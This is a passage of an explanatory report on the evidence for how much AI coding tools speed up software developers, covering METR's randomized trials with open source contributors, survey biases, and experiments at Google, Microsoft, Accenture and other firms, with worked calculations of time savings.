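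When estimating time saved, people may also count work they would never have started without AI. Anthropic's staff estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work was of this kind, including dashboards and other conveniences that weren't worth building by hand. METR gives an example of how much such work can inflate a speed estimate. An academic spends four hours of a 40-hour week building a website with AI, a job that would have taken 120 hours without it. Doing the whole week's work by hand would have taken 156 hours, which makes the academic 3.9 times as fast. But the academic wouldn't have built the site without AI, so the real benefit is whatever the site is worth.

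Expectations can influence the answers too. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains in value of any group in its survey. METR weakly favors the explanation that these employees knew people tend to overestimate and corrected for it, though they may have corrected too far. METR's researchers also looked closely at seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. They could see public work from only two, and were confident that both had overstated the gain.

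### Why an estimate could be too low

Some developers probably save more time than they think. Several engineers told Anthropic that their coding skills were fading as they delegated more. Such engineers would now need longer to do the work without AI than they remember needing, so they would underestimate the time it saves. A developer who has let AI write the tests for a year may also underestimate the savings, having forgotten that writing them used to take an afternoon.

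Developers can also underestimate the time AI saves by counting time they spend waiting for it. A developer who reviews someone else's pull request while an agent works for an hour may include that hour in the time the coding task took, even though they spent it on other work.

Other benefits appear later or in a different task. About 9% of the Claude Code tasks Anthropic examined were small improvements people usually put off, such as tidying badly organized code. These take time now and may save time for months, but someone estimating how long the task takes has no reason to include the later savings. A task that a developer would have abandoned without AI has no completion time to compare with, so the question doesn't apply to it.

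Nobody has measured the net effect of these errors across the surveys. The surveys are more likely to overestimate the time saved than to underestimate it, because METR notes that published survey estimates have generally exceeded the results of experiments. However, part of that difference may reflect a real increase in the time AI saves, since most of the relevant experiments date from 2024 or earlier and most of the surveys came later, when agents could do much more.

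### The case for surveys

One reason to keep running surveys is that they produce results quickly. METR finished collecting answers in April 2026 and published the results on 11 May. Trials take longer, and METR expects them to become more expensive as the extra effort of working without AI grows. Researchers may therefore have little evidence about this year's tools besides surveys.

Surveys can also cover many projects. The 133 people in CNCF's first results came from nearly 100 projects. To run a trial across that many, researchers would have to persuade each project's volunteers to let them randomly assign when the volunteers could use AI, and to record their hours.

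Much of what AI does for developers leaves no trace in a repository. In Anthropic's survey, 42% of respondents used Claude every day to understand existing code, which may save hours without producing a commit. A log of finished work also couldn't show that 27% of it would never have been done without AI. Only the people who did the work can estimate that share, and their estimates are imprecise.

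Changes to the survey could make the answers more reliable. METR recommends asking managers how much more value their staff produce, since managers may judge this more impartially. It also suggests giving the answers consequences. Its median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month, but nobody had to pay. In a future survey, METR would like to take the tools away from some randomly chosen respondents for a month. It also wants to question the same people again. They expect AI to multiply the value of their work by 2.5 in March 2027, and a survey that month would show whether they think it has.

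## METR's trials with experienced open source developers

In the first half of 2025, METR ran the experiment that comes closest to testing the Linux Foundation's figure. It recruited regular contributors to open source projects, had them work on those projects as usual, and randomly assigned which tasks they could use AI for. The developers expected AI to save them time and afterwards believed it had, but their recorded times were 19% longer on tasks where they could use it.

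### How the trial worked

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with 16 developers and 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. Most of the developers had over a decade of experience as software engineers. On average, the developers had worked on their projects for five years and made 1,500 commits to them. The projects were about ten years old and averaged 1.1 million lines of code and 710 contributors. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

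Each developer began by listing real work that the project needed, such as bugs to fix and features to add. METR asked them to break up anything that would take more than two hours. For every task, the developer forecast how long it would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin toss then determined whether the developer could use AI on that task. Because developers defined each task and made their forecasts before the toss, they couldn't pick an easier task after learning that AI was off limits, and the result couldn't influence their forecasts.

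If the toss allowed AI, developers could use any AI tools they liked, or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in chatbot and agent, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. METR provided subscriptions and a live training session. If the toss ruled AI out, developers couldn't use any generative AI, including autocomplete based on language models, but they could still use search engines.

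Developers did the tasks in any order they liked, submitted each one as a pull request and made any changes the reviewer asked for. They recorded how long they worked before the review and how long they spent on revisions after it, and METR added the two times together. The total includes time spent reading code, testing, waiting for the AI and fixing its mistakes, but not the reviewer's time.

The developers recorded their own times, so METR checked them against screen recordings. For tasks with recordings, the developers' times implied a slowdown of 24% and the recording lengths implied 25%, so careless timekeeping doesn't explain the result. The researchers also watched 143 hours of the recordings and labeled what the developers were doing, to within about ten seconds. Developers had used AI on three of 54 tasks where the rules forbade it. They never prompted a model on about 16% of the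 recorded tasks where AI was allowed. The trial therefore measured the effect of being allowed to use AI, and the effect of actually using it was probably somewhat larger.

### How METR calculated the 19%

Developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. A simple comparison of the average times shows a 34% increase with AI. However, the coin tosses happened to put slightly harder tasks in the AI group, judging by the forecasts developers had made beforehand. METR corrected for this by fitting an equation to all the tasks:

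log(time) = *a* + *b* × AI + *d* × log(forecast time without AI) + error

Here AI is 1 if the developer could use it and 0 if not. The forecast is a proxy for the task's difficulty, so *b* reflects the difference in time between AI and non-AI tasks that developers expected to be equally long. Taking logarithms makes this a proportional difference. A half-hour task that takes six minutes longer counts the same as a five-hour task that takes an hour longer, since both increases are 20%. The proportional change in time is *e* to the power of *b*, minus one. METR's estimate of 19% more time corresponds to a *b* of about 0.174, since *e* to the power of 0.174 is about 1.19.

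In a later post, METR (2026) gives the confidence interval as 2% to 39% more time, so AI may have slowed these developers badly or hardly at all. Most of the other ways METR calculated the uncertainty gave similar intervals, but one that treated the 16 developers as a random sample of a larger group gave a somewhat wider one. Because the published interval starts only two points above zero, a wider one could include a small speedup.

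The 19% slowdown itself held up better when the researchers changed their assumptions. For example, 27 pull requests had not been through review when the study ended, so METR filled in the missing revision times with averages. Replacing those averages with extreme values, in favor of AI or against it, still gave slowdowns of 14% to 23%. Including only the developers who finished all their assigned tasks gave a slowdown of 21%.

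### What developers and experts expected

The table compares the measured change in time with what the developers and outside experts thought it would be. A minus sign means tasks take less time with AI.

| Estimate | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' belief after the study | −20% |
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | −38% |
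| Measured | +19% |

For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the developers expected to need 76 minutes with it and later thought they had needed 80, but they actually needed 119. The experts knew the design of the study and had a financial incentive to be accurate, but their forecasts were even further from the result.

Developers misjudged how AI would affect their times, but they were reasonably good at predicting which tasks would take longest. The correlation between forecast and actual times was 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it, where 1 is a perfect match.

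The evidence that developers overestimated the time AI saved them is stronger than the evidence that AI slowed them down. If the true effect were at the bottom of the confidence interval, with tasks taking only 2% longer, the developers' belief that they had saved 20% would still be wrong by 22 percentage points. At the measured slowdown of 19%, the gap is 39 points. As far as METR knows, this is the only study that has both asked people how AI affected their time on real work and measured the effect for the same people.

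One possible reason for the gap is that AI made the work feel easier, and people who finish a task less tired might assume they finished it sooner. One developer said tasks with AI "felt like less effort", though another noticed no difference. After the study, 69% of the developers continued to use Cursor, but they might reasonably prefer a slower, more comfortable way of working, in which case their continued use is poor evidence that it saves time.

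### Why AI may have slowed the work

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations. They found evidence for five and against six, and reached no clear conclusion on the other ten. They warn that the data were too limited to test each explanation properly, so these findings are suggestive at best.

One of the five factors is the developers' optimism about AI. Nobody had to use it, so developers who realized it was slowing them down could have gone back to working without it, and being allowed to use it would have slowed them only a little. They kept using it because they thought it was helping.

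The developers also knew their projects very well, which left less for AI to contribute. The slowdown was greater on tasks they had rated as familiar or could do from memory. AI was more useful on unfamiliar work. One developer who was new to Git hooks (scripts that run automatically at points such as saving a change) thought the job would have taken three hours longer without AI.

Some of what the developers knew wasn't written down anywhere. One developer said the AI had no information about an unusual case in which new code had to stay compatible with old data, so it couldn't identify a particular line as necessary. The size of the projects also caused problems. Another developer reported that the AI "made some weird changes in other parts of the code", which took time to find and remove.

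The AI's suggestions were often not good enough. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of them, and had already spent time requesting, reading and perhaps testing the ones they rejected. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before throwing out all the changes and starting again by hand. Three-quarters of the developers said they read every line of the AI code they accepted, and more than half said they often had to make major changes to it. In the recordings, developers spent about 9% of their time on AI-allowed tasks reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output and about 4% waiting for it.

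It is less clear whether developers took longer because they did more. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, looked at ten of the developers and found that they added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines of code per task when they could use AI. If these were useful features or tests, some of the extra time was well spent, but AI can also produce longer code that does the same thing. The developers who said that AI had led them to expand their tasks were slowed down less than the others, although extra work should have slowed them down more.

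### How far the result applies

METR randomized each of the 246 tasks separately, which makes its estimate reasonably precise for this group, despite the common objection that 16 developers are too few. But this doesn't establish that other developers would get the same result. METR found participants through its own professional networks and by approaching active contributors to popular projects, so, like the Linux Foundation's respondents, they weren't a random sample of open source developers.

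The projects were also unusual, since few open source projects have a million lines of code or hundreds of contributors. Few contributors have five years' experience with a single project. Becker and colleagues point out that their result is consistent with AI saving a lot of time on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. Most randomized experiments on other groups, many of which used simpler tasks, have found that AI saves time.

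Some critics blame the slowdown on inexperience with Cursor, which only 44% of the developers had used before. Kwa also attributes the gap between the developers' beliefs and the measured results partly to inexperience with AI. The trial offers limited support for these explanations. The slowdown stayed about the same when the researchers left out each developer's first eight tasks with AI, and it didn't shrink noticeably over the first 50 hours of Cursor use. Only one developer appeared to have more than 50 hours, and that person was about 25% faster with AI. After publication, a second developer told METR that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for over 100 hours before the study. AI had slowed that developer down, and combining the two brought the estimated effect for experienced users to roughly zero, though two people are too few to establish how much practice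 helps.

The hourly pay gave participants a reason to work slowly, but it applied equally with and without AI. It could have created a false slowdown only if people stalled more on the AI tasks. The effect of the limit on task length is harder to assess, because short, clearly defined tasks should suit AI but also suit an expert who already knows what to change.

The age of the tools is the most important objection to using the trial to judge the Linux Foundation's figure. Developers did most of the tasks in February and March 2025, more than a year before the foundation's survey. Even then, Becker and colleagues had early evidence that agents working alone with Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a fix on some of the same projects, though they usually left out documentation and tests or broke the project's style rules. The researchers thought better models might soon save these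 developers time.

### The follow-up trial

METR began a second trial in August 2025 to find out. Ten of the original developers returned, and 47 others joined from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories. METR again chose at random which tasks they could use AI for, but now paid them $50 an hour. During the year, coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex had become much more popular among open source developers.

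METR published the results in February 2026 in the post *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026). The next table compares them with the original result.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 in the first trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 who returned | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 newly recruited | −4% | −15% to +9% |

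A task that takes ten hours without AI would have taken 11.9 hours with it in the first trial, and 8.2 hours in the follow-up for the developers who returned. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, states that the follow-up left the original group's estimate "essentially unchanged". The estimate had moved by 37 percentage points, from a 19% increase in time to an 18% decrease. The most likely explanation is that the reviewers compared 19% with 18% and overlooked the minus sign.

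Both new intervals include zero, so neither group's results alone establish that AI saved time. The evidence that something changed between the trials is stronger, because chance alone would rarely produce a shift this large, assuming the two estimates are independent. Part of the shift could still come from which ten people returned and which tasks they chose to submit.

Neither interval reaches a 52% reduction, so the follow-up is hard to reconcile with AI halving the time on the tasks that developers submitted. But METR considers the results unreliable and thinks they probably understate the saving because of the tasks developers left out.

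A growing number of developers declined to take part, telling METR that they didn't want to do half their work without AI, even for pay. The lower pay rate probably put off others. The trial therefore missed some of the people who expected the most from AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants told METR that they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it.

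Other problems arose after tasks were randomly assigned. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they couldn't use AI on it, and one finished none of those tasks. If the unfinished tasks were the hardest, the remaining non-AI times would be too short, and AI would look less useful than it was. Developers who used agents also had trouble recording their time, because they often worked on something unrelated while an agent was running. METR considers these problems less serious than the missing developers and tasks.

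### How withheld tasks change the estimate

Suppose a developer has ten tasks, each of which would take four hours without AI. On seven of them, AI slows the developer slightly, and each takes 4.2 hours. On the other three, AI does nearly all the work, and each takes 48 minutes. The ten tasks then take 31.8 hours instead of 40, about 20% less.

The next table shows the result a perfectly run trial would tend to produce if the developer withheld some of the three tasks on which AI helps most.

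| Tasks withheld | Time without AI for the tasks submitted | Time with AI | Change in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 hours | 31.8 hours | −20% |
| One | 36 hours | 31.0 hours | −14% |
| Two | 32 hours | 30.2 hours | −6% |
| Three | 28 hours | 29.4 hours | +5% |

With all three tasks withheld, the trial shows that AI slows the developer down, even though it saves a fifth of the time overall. Randomization makes the result right for the submitted tasks, but it can't correct for tasks that were never submitted. Recruiting more developers who withhold tasks in the same way wouldn't help either.

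METR thinks the missing tasks and developers are a minority, which limits the error, but a few missing tasks can still cause a large error if they are long. For example, a developer might submit 11 two-hour tasks and save 18% of the time on them, as the returning developers did, but withhold one 20-hour task that AI cuts to two hours. The total for all 12 tasks would fall from 42 hours to about 20, a reduction of 52%, but the trial would measure a reduction of only 18%. This doesn't mean the Linux Foundation's figure is right, because the foundation asked about a typical task, which in this example is one of the 11 two-hour tasks.

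The example also assumes that the developer's figure of 20 hours is accurate. Much of the case for a larger true time saving depends on what developers say about the tasks they withheld, and the first trial showed that developers can be badly wrong about how much AI helps them. Their refusal to work without AI is good evidence of what they expect from it and how much they enjoy using it, but weaker evidence of how much time it saves.

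*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tried to use the follow-up data to estimate the size of the problem. The data implied an overall speedup of about 6%, with estimates for different kinds of tasks and developers ranging from about 5% to 25%. Giving more weight to the tasks and developers that the trial probably missed raised the overall figure to about 20%. The analysis deliberately used values that favored AI to see how much selection might matter, and its author did not offer 20% as a best guess.

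Based on conversations with participants, METR thought AI was probably saving developers more time in early 2026 than in early 2025, but it called its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

### What METR has published since

The February post set out several ways to avoid the selection problem, each with a drawback. METR could run shorter, more intensive experiments and pay more, so that people would accept working without AI. It could let some developers use AI on everything and others on nothing, which would remove the incentive to withhold particular tasks. But AI enthusiasts would then have even more reason to refuse to take part, and METR would need more participants for an equally precise result. It could also give everyone the same task. Developers couldn't then withhold anything, but they would no longer be working on their own projects.

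METR has since tried a version of the last design. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on 30 November 2026, describes a pilot in which every participant had eight working hours to make the same script run faster. The script fine-tunes an AI model, meaning it trains the model further for a particular purpose. Participants were randomly assigned to work with Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast.

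That is a 45% reduction in time compared with using an older AI model. Everyone in the pilot used AI, so it can't show how much time either model saves over working by hand. The size of the difference between the models does suggest that a year-old estimate can be well out of date. Optimizing a program also has a clear score, unlike fixing a bug in a large project to a maintainer's satisfaction, which usually doesn't.

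In an earlier study, Amy Deng at METR (2026) analyzed activity logs instead of running an experiment. The logs were 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of METR's technical staff produced in January 2026. Deng used a language model to estimate, from each transcript, how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the same successful work without AI. She divided this by the time the person had spent, counting each ten-minute period in which they typed at least one message. The speed ratios ranged from about 1.5 to 13, equivalent to time reductions of 33% to 92%.

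Deng regards these ratios as a rough upper limit on the real gain. The transcripts cover only the tasks people chose to give to AI, and some of those tasks weren't worth doing by hand. The language model's time estimates also tended to be longer than people's for the same work. In a small check, staff members' own estimates of their speedup were all lower than the ones from the transcripts. This is the opposite of the pattern in the 2025 trial, but it doesn't show that the staff underestimated their speedup, because the transcript figures are also estimates.

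The person with the highest ratio ran more than two agents at once on average, while the others mostly ran one. A trial that times tasks one by one may not measure all of the benefit of running several agents at once.

No entry up to 16 November 2026 in *Notes*, METR's list of less formal research updates, repeats the developer trial. The follow-up remains the latest METR trial to compare developers' times with and without AI on their own open source projects. Its data collection began nine months before the midpoint of the Linux Foundation's survey.

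### What the perception gap means for the 52%

METR's first trial shows that a group of experienced developers can be wrong even about whether AI saves them time. These developers had better grounds for an opinion than most survey respondents, because they had just spent weeks doing comparable tasks with and without AI and recording how long each took. The Linux Foundation's respondents had to answer from general experience. Their agreement that AI saves time therefore does not prove that it does.

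Correcting the 52% for the gap METR found gives different answers depending on how the gap is expressed, and METR's data give no reason to prefer one method over the other. METR's developers overestimated the saving by 39 percentage points, and subtracting 39 from 52 leaves a reduction of 13%. The gap can also be expressed as a ratio. The developers believed that tasks took 0.80 times as long with AI, but the real figure was 1.19, so the true time was about 1.49 times what they believed. The Linux Foundation's respondents said that tasks take 0.48 times as long, and multiplying this by 1.49 gives 0.71, a reduction of 29%.

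Either correction would also assume that different people, using tools a year newer, make the same mistake to the same degree, which may not be true. It is easy to mistake a small loss for a small gain, but a developer whose agent finishes a day's work in ten minutes is unlikely to get the direction wrong, though they may misjudge the size of the saving. By 2026, people had also had more time to learn what the tools do badly. But agents make it harder to keep track of time, as METR found when its participants struggled to record their hours. The error in the 2026 survey could therefore be smaller or larger than in METR's trial. METR's report on the follow-up gives no new comparison of what developers believed with what they achieved.

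The two studies also measured somewhat different things. The Linux Foundation's 52% is for time spent writing code, while METR timed everything a developer did to complete a task, including revisions after review. In METR's recordings, developers with access to AI spent a smaller share of their time actively writing code and looking for information, and spent much of the rest prompting the AI, waiting for it and checking its output. A developer could spend half as long writing code and still take longer to finish the task, so one who told the Linux Foundation that AI had halved their coding time might be right.

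## Randomized experiments in companies and laboratories

METR's developers were experts working on projects they knew well. Other researchers have tested AI tools on freelancers, Google engineers and thousands of company employees, and most of their experiments found that AI saved time. The best-known result, from 2022, is a 56% reduction in time, which is close to the Linux Foundation's 52%. However, it comes from one short exercise, and experiments on more realistic work have found savings of about 20%.

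### A small web server written from scratch

The 56% comes from *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023). In May and June 2022, shortly before GitHub Copilot became generally available, the researchers hired 95 programmers through Upwork, a website for freelancers, to write a simple web server in JavaScript. They randomly chose which programmers could use Copilot, which at the time suggested the next lines of code, or a whole function, as the programmer typed. The others could search the web for help as usual. The server only had to turn a written request into the correct reply, not handle real network traffic. The researchers measured how long each programmer took to write code that passed 12 automatic tests. Faster programmers earned more, from $20 for over two and a half hours to $160 for half an hour or less.

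Thirty-five people in each group finished the task, while 10 with Copilot and 15 without it did not. Among those who finished, people with Copilot took 71 minutes on average and the others took 161, a reduction of 55.8% (95% confidence interval 21% to 89%). If Copilot helped some slow programmers finish who would otherwise have given up, their long times raised the average only in the Copilot group, and the true saving was larger.

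The task suited Copilot because it required no knowledge of an existing program and no reviewer had to approve the result. Simple web servers are also a common exercise, so Copilot's training data probably included many examples. Three of the four authors worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which sells Copilot.

Peng and colleagues also asked the programmers who used Copilot how much it had raised their productivity, and the average answer was 35%. A 35% rise in productivity would cut time by 26%, less than half the reduction the researchers measured. These programmers underestimated the benefit of AI, whereas METR's developers overestimated it. However, the programmers without Copilot watched a one-minute video about it, guessed how much it would have helped, and also averaged 35%. The users' estimates may therefore have reflected their expectations more than their experience,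 and the same could be true of the Linux Foundation's respondents.

### One realistic task at Google

In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 Google software engineers a task closer to everyday work. In June and July 2024, each engineer had to add a service that logged messages from a made-up product, starting from ten files and 474 lines of unfamiliar code. They also had to update the test files and get every test to pass.

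The researchers randomly assigned half of the participants to have three AI features in Google's own code editor. One completed code as they typed, another adapted pasted code to fit its new location, and the third wrote or changed code from a request in plain language. The other half switched these features off. The researchers used activity logs to measure how long the work took, including searching and debugging as well as writing code.

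The engineers with AI took 96 minutes on average, compared with 114 minutes for the others, a reduction of 16%. Like METR, the researchers then compared the logarithms of the times, and after adjusting for how well the engineers knew the programming language and the subject, they found a reduction of 26%. But by chance, 44% of the engineers in the AI group spent at least five hours a day on coding, compared with 28% in the other group, and these heavy coders took about a third less time on the task with or without AI. Adjusting for coding hours, seniority and previous use of AI tools brought the estimate down to 21%.

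The 95% confidence interval around that 21% runs from 40% less time to 3% more. Paradis and colleagues report that AI made the engineers significantly faster, which is true of the simple comparison between the groups, but the effect is no longer statistically significant after the adjustment.

Google's confidence interval doesn't reach 52%, but Google timed the whole job, not just the coding. If coding took up 40% of the job, a 52% saving on coding would shorten the whole job by about 21%, matching Google's result, so the two are compatible.

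### Finished work at three companies

A tool that speeds up a two-hour test may not help people get more done over several months. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) analyzed experiments in which three companies gave randomly chosen developers access to Copilot to help decide whether to adopt it. The researchers counted the pull requests each developer completed per week. Copilot was still mainly an autocomplete tool at the time.

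| Company | Period | Developers | What chance decided | Change in pull requests among Copilot users | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | September 2022 to April 2023 | 1,746 | Who got access | +27% | 13 points |
| Accenture | July to December 2023 | 320 | Who got access | +18% | 19 points |
| Unnamed electronics manufacturer | September to October 2023 | 3,054 | When each team got access | +54% | 43 points |
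| All three combined | | 4,867 | | +26% | 10 points |

A standard error measures how far an estimate is likely to be off by chance. The 95% confidence interval for the combined result, which extends about two standard errors either way, is roughly 6% to 46%. The combined number of participants is a little lower than the sum for the three companies, mainly because Cui and colleagues dropped Microsoft employees who weren't software developers. The manufacturer supplied more than half of the participants but has only about 6% of the weight in the combined estimate, because its teams differed in access for just a few weeks. Microsoft has about 64% of the weight.

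The 26% is the estimated effect on developers who took up Copilot because their company offered it. Many didn't take it up at first. At Microsoft, only 8.5% signed up in the first two weeks, and two reminder emails in February 2023 raised the share to 42.5%. To estimate the effect on users, the researchers essentially divided the difference in output between the two groups by the difference in their use of Copilot. Suppose 40% of the group with access use Copilot, nobody in the other group does, and the group with access completes 10% more pull requests. If access does nothing for people who ignore it, users must be completing 25% more (10% / 0.40).

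The same division multiplies the chance error by 2.5, which helps explain why an experiment with thousands of developers has such a wide interval. Output also varies widely from week to week. Microsoft's developers completed no pull requests in nearly two-thirds of the weeks and averaged less than one a week.

Completing 26% more pull requests equals a 21% reduction in the time each one takes (1 − 1 / 1.26), but only if developers spend the same hours on them and they stay the same size. Let *h* be the new hours divided by the old hours, and *s* the new average size divided by the old one. For the same amount of work, the formula is:

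time reduction = 1 − *h* / (1.26 × *s*)

Small changes in either assumption have a large effect:

| Hours spent on pull requests | Size of the average pull request | Time reduction for the same work |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | 21% |
| 10% more | Unchanged | 13% |
| Unchanged | 10% smaller | 12% |
| 10% more | 10% smaller | 3% |
| Unchanged | 10% larger | 28% |

Cui and colleagues expect the size of pull requests to stay fairly stable, because each company has its own conventions about what belongs in one. It is less certain that coding hours stayed the same, because developers in Boysel's earlier research with Hoffmann and others spent more of their time coding after they got Copilot. Some of the extra output at these companies may therefore have come from more hours of coding.

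A second experiment at Accenture was abandoned after layoffs affected 42% of the participants. Its estimate was a 39% fall in pull requests, with a standard error of 37 points. Including it would lower the combined gain to 21%, equivalent to 18% less time per pull request.

The evidence on quality is mixed. When developers used Copilot, reviewers at Microsoft approved their pull requests about 10% more often, but at Accenture the share of builds (attempts to turn the code into a working program) that succeeded fell by about 17%.

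### Whether the next developer loses the time again

Time saved in writing code is worth less if the next developer takes longer to change it. In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) tested whether this happens, using 151 participants, nearly all professional developers, between October 2024 and January 2025. Some participants added a feature to a small Java web application for finding recipes, with or without AI. Others then added another feature to the resulting code without AI.

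In the first stage, the median time was 30.7% shorter with AI, but the researchers didn't decide at random who used it. They assigned AI to people who already used it regularly and preferred working that way, to reduce the risk of participants breaking the rules. The two groups could therefore have differed in speed even without AI. The AI group included more Java beginners, which probably slowed it down, but other differences could have favored it. The researchers treat the time saving as an observation, not proof that AI caused it.

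Some of the times were also self-reported estimates. Nearly half of the participants took breaks or spread the work over several sessions, so their automatically recorded start and finish times were unreliable. The researchers emailed them, along with others whose recorded times were very long, and replaced 67 of the recorded times with participants' own estimates to the nearest half hour.

Developers in the second stage were randomly assigned to inherit code written with or without AI. The 40 who inherited code written with AI took a median of 136 minutes, compared with 173 minutes for the 35 who inherited code written without it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower, so the 37-minute advantage could easily be due to chance. The two groups rated their productivity almost equally, at 3.95 and 4.06 out of 5, and their code scored similarly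 on an automatic measure of quality.

Borg and colleagues found no sign that AI had made the code harder to change, but their experiment could easily have missed a moderate problem. They had planned for 128 people in the second stage and got 75. The interval includes a slowdown of 38 minutes, which is 22% of the time developers needed for code written without AI.

The application was also small, at about 2,500 lines, and each piece of code went through only one further change. One participant used AI to add 10,788 lines, about 90% of them comments, tests and a ready-made library. A single follow-up task may not show how much work it takes to maintain that much material for years, and the researchers list excess code among the risks that need more study.

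### Experiments with AI agents

In these experiments, people used AI mostly for suggestions, answers or parts of a task. There are fewer controlled tests of agents. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) reviewed research on AI and productivity in May and classed every study it covered as a test of code completion or chat.

A year earlier, Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025) compared an agent, OpenHands, with Copilot. According to the newsletter RDEL's *How do coding agents compare to copilots for developer productivity?*, 20 experienced Copilot users tried both, with the order and type of task assigned at random. They completed 60% of tasks correctly with the agent and 25% with Copilot.

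Among people who got a task right, the agent also cut the time they actively spent on it by about half. The reduction is close to the Linux Foundation's estimate, but it compares one AI tool with another, and everyone was new to agents. It leaves out failed attempts, so the two tools' averages cover different tasks. Active time also excludes periods when the agent worked alone.

The largest experiment with recent models took place in August 2026. In *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development*, Bennett and colleagues (2026) at Stanford randomly assigned 6,806 employees of an Indian IT services firm to work without AI, with Copilot limited to the small model Claude Haiku, or with Copilot offering Haiku and the stronger models Claude Sonnet and Opus. It is unclear from the public registration whether participants could use Copilot as an agent, but a budget of $100 in AI credit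 for half a day's work would be enough for that.

Participants worked in two blocks of three and a half hours, with seven tasks in each. They added features to a document-management application whose code had never appeared online, so the models couldn't have learned it in training. In one block the tasks came as precise specifications, while in the other participants had to work out the requirements from an interview with a colleague who wasn't a programmer. Hidden tests then scored their code.

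This design avoids a problem in METR's follow-up trial, where people declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. The firm removed everyone's existing AI tools beforehand without announcing it. Participants learned their group only when they logged in, so developers who expected to be much faster with AI had no advance reason to stay away.

Even a clear result would be hard to compare with the 52%, because the experiment fixes the time and measures the score. Suppose people earn 40% of the points without AI and 60% with it. They earn 1.5 times as many points in the same time, which is equivalent to a 33% time reduction if every point takes equally long to earn. But participants can choose the order of the tasks, and many will start with the easy ones. Later points would then take longer to earn, so the true reduction would be more than 33%.

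The choice of tasks also makes AI look less useful, because the researchers removed any task that the strongest model solved on its first attempt, and those are probably the tasks on which AI saves a developer the most time. But about 2,560 of the 6,806 employees were in roles such as sales and don't normally write code. All of these employees got AI, and the researchers counted their score without it as zero, so including them would make AI look more useful than it is to developers. The groups to compare with the Linux Foundation's survey are the 849 technical staff without AI and the roughly 3,400 with it. The registration of 10 August describes the plan and contains no results.

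*Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (October 2026) did measure time, comparing how long developers at a robotics company took on six tasks with an agent and without AI. Each task had a limit of 30 to 60 minutes, which can hide part of a time saving. If a task with a one-hour limit would take two hours without AI and takes half an hour with it, the true reduction is 75%, but the measured reduction is 50%. The team lead who rated the code knew which solutions involved the agent, so the ratings could reflect the lead's opinion of AI as well as the quality of the work.

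### Why the results differ

*One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) summarizes a review of 39 studies, which concluded that AI's effect depends heavily on the type of task, the developer's experience and how well the developer knows the code. The four main experiments also differ in what they measured.

| Experiment | Tools tested | Work | Outcome | Time reduction with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Copilot, mid-2022 | Small web server from scratch | Time to pass the tests | 56% (21% to 89%) |
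| Cui and colleagues | Copilot, 2022–2023 | Ordinary company work | Pull requests per week | 21% (6% to 32%), if hours and size stay fixed |
| Paradis and colleagues | Google's internal tools, mid-2024 | New service in unfamiliar code | Time on the whole task | 21% (40% less time to 3% more) |
| Borg and colleagues, first stage | Mostly Copilot, ChatGPT and Cursor, late 2024 | New feature in a small application | Time on the whole task, partly self-reported | 31% (median, not randomized) |

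The oldest tool has the largest saving, so better models can't explain the pattern. Some of it may be due to chance. If the true savings in the web server experiment and Google's experiment were the same, a gap as large as the one between 56% and 21% would occur by chance about one time in ten.

Small, self-contained tasks probably favor AI, because all the information the tool needs fits in the instructions. Borg and colleagues describe an experiment at ANZ Bank in which about 100 people solved short programming exercises in Python and were 42% faster with Copilot. But AI doesn't always save time on simple tasks. In an Anthropic experiment, engineers used a programming library that was new to them, some with help from an assistant built on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The assistant could write complete, correct solutions, yet people with it took 23 minutes and the others 25, a difference that could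 be chance. According to PPC Land's *AI coding tools could be stealing tomorrow's expertise while boosting today's productivity*, some participants spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

Results differ on how experience affects the gains from AI. Less experienced developers gained more in the web server experiment and at Microsoft, while Google's data weakly suggested that senior engineers gained more, though that difference could be due to chance. The results may differ partly because general experience and knowledge of a particular codebase have different effects. A senior engineer working on unfamiliar code can use AI to navigate it and has the skill to spot the AI's mistakes. METR's developers, who were slower with AI, already knew the code they were working on.

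Practice with the tools may also help. In the first stage of the recipe experiment, the most regular AI users took an estimated 56% less time, adjusted for Java skill, while the AI group as a whole took 31% less. But only 16 people were in that category, and people who benefit most from AI are also the most likely to become regular users. At Google, engineers who used AI tools more often didn't gain significantly more from them.

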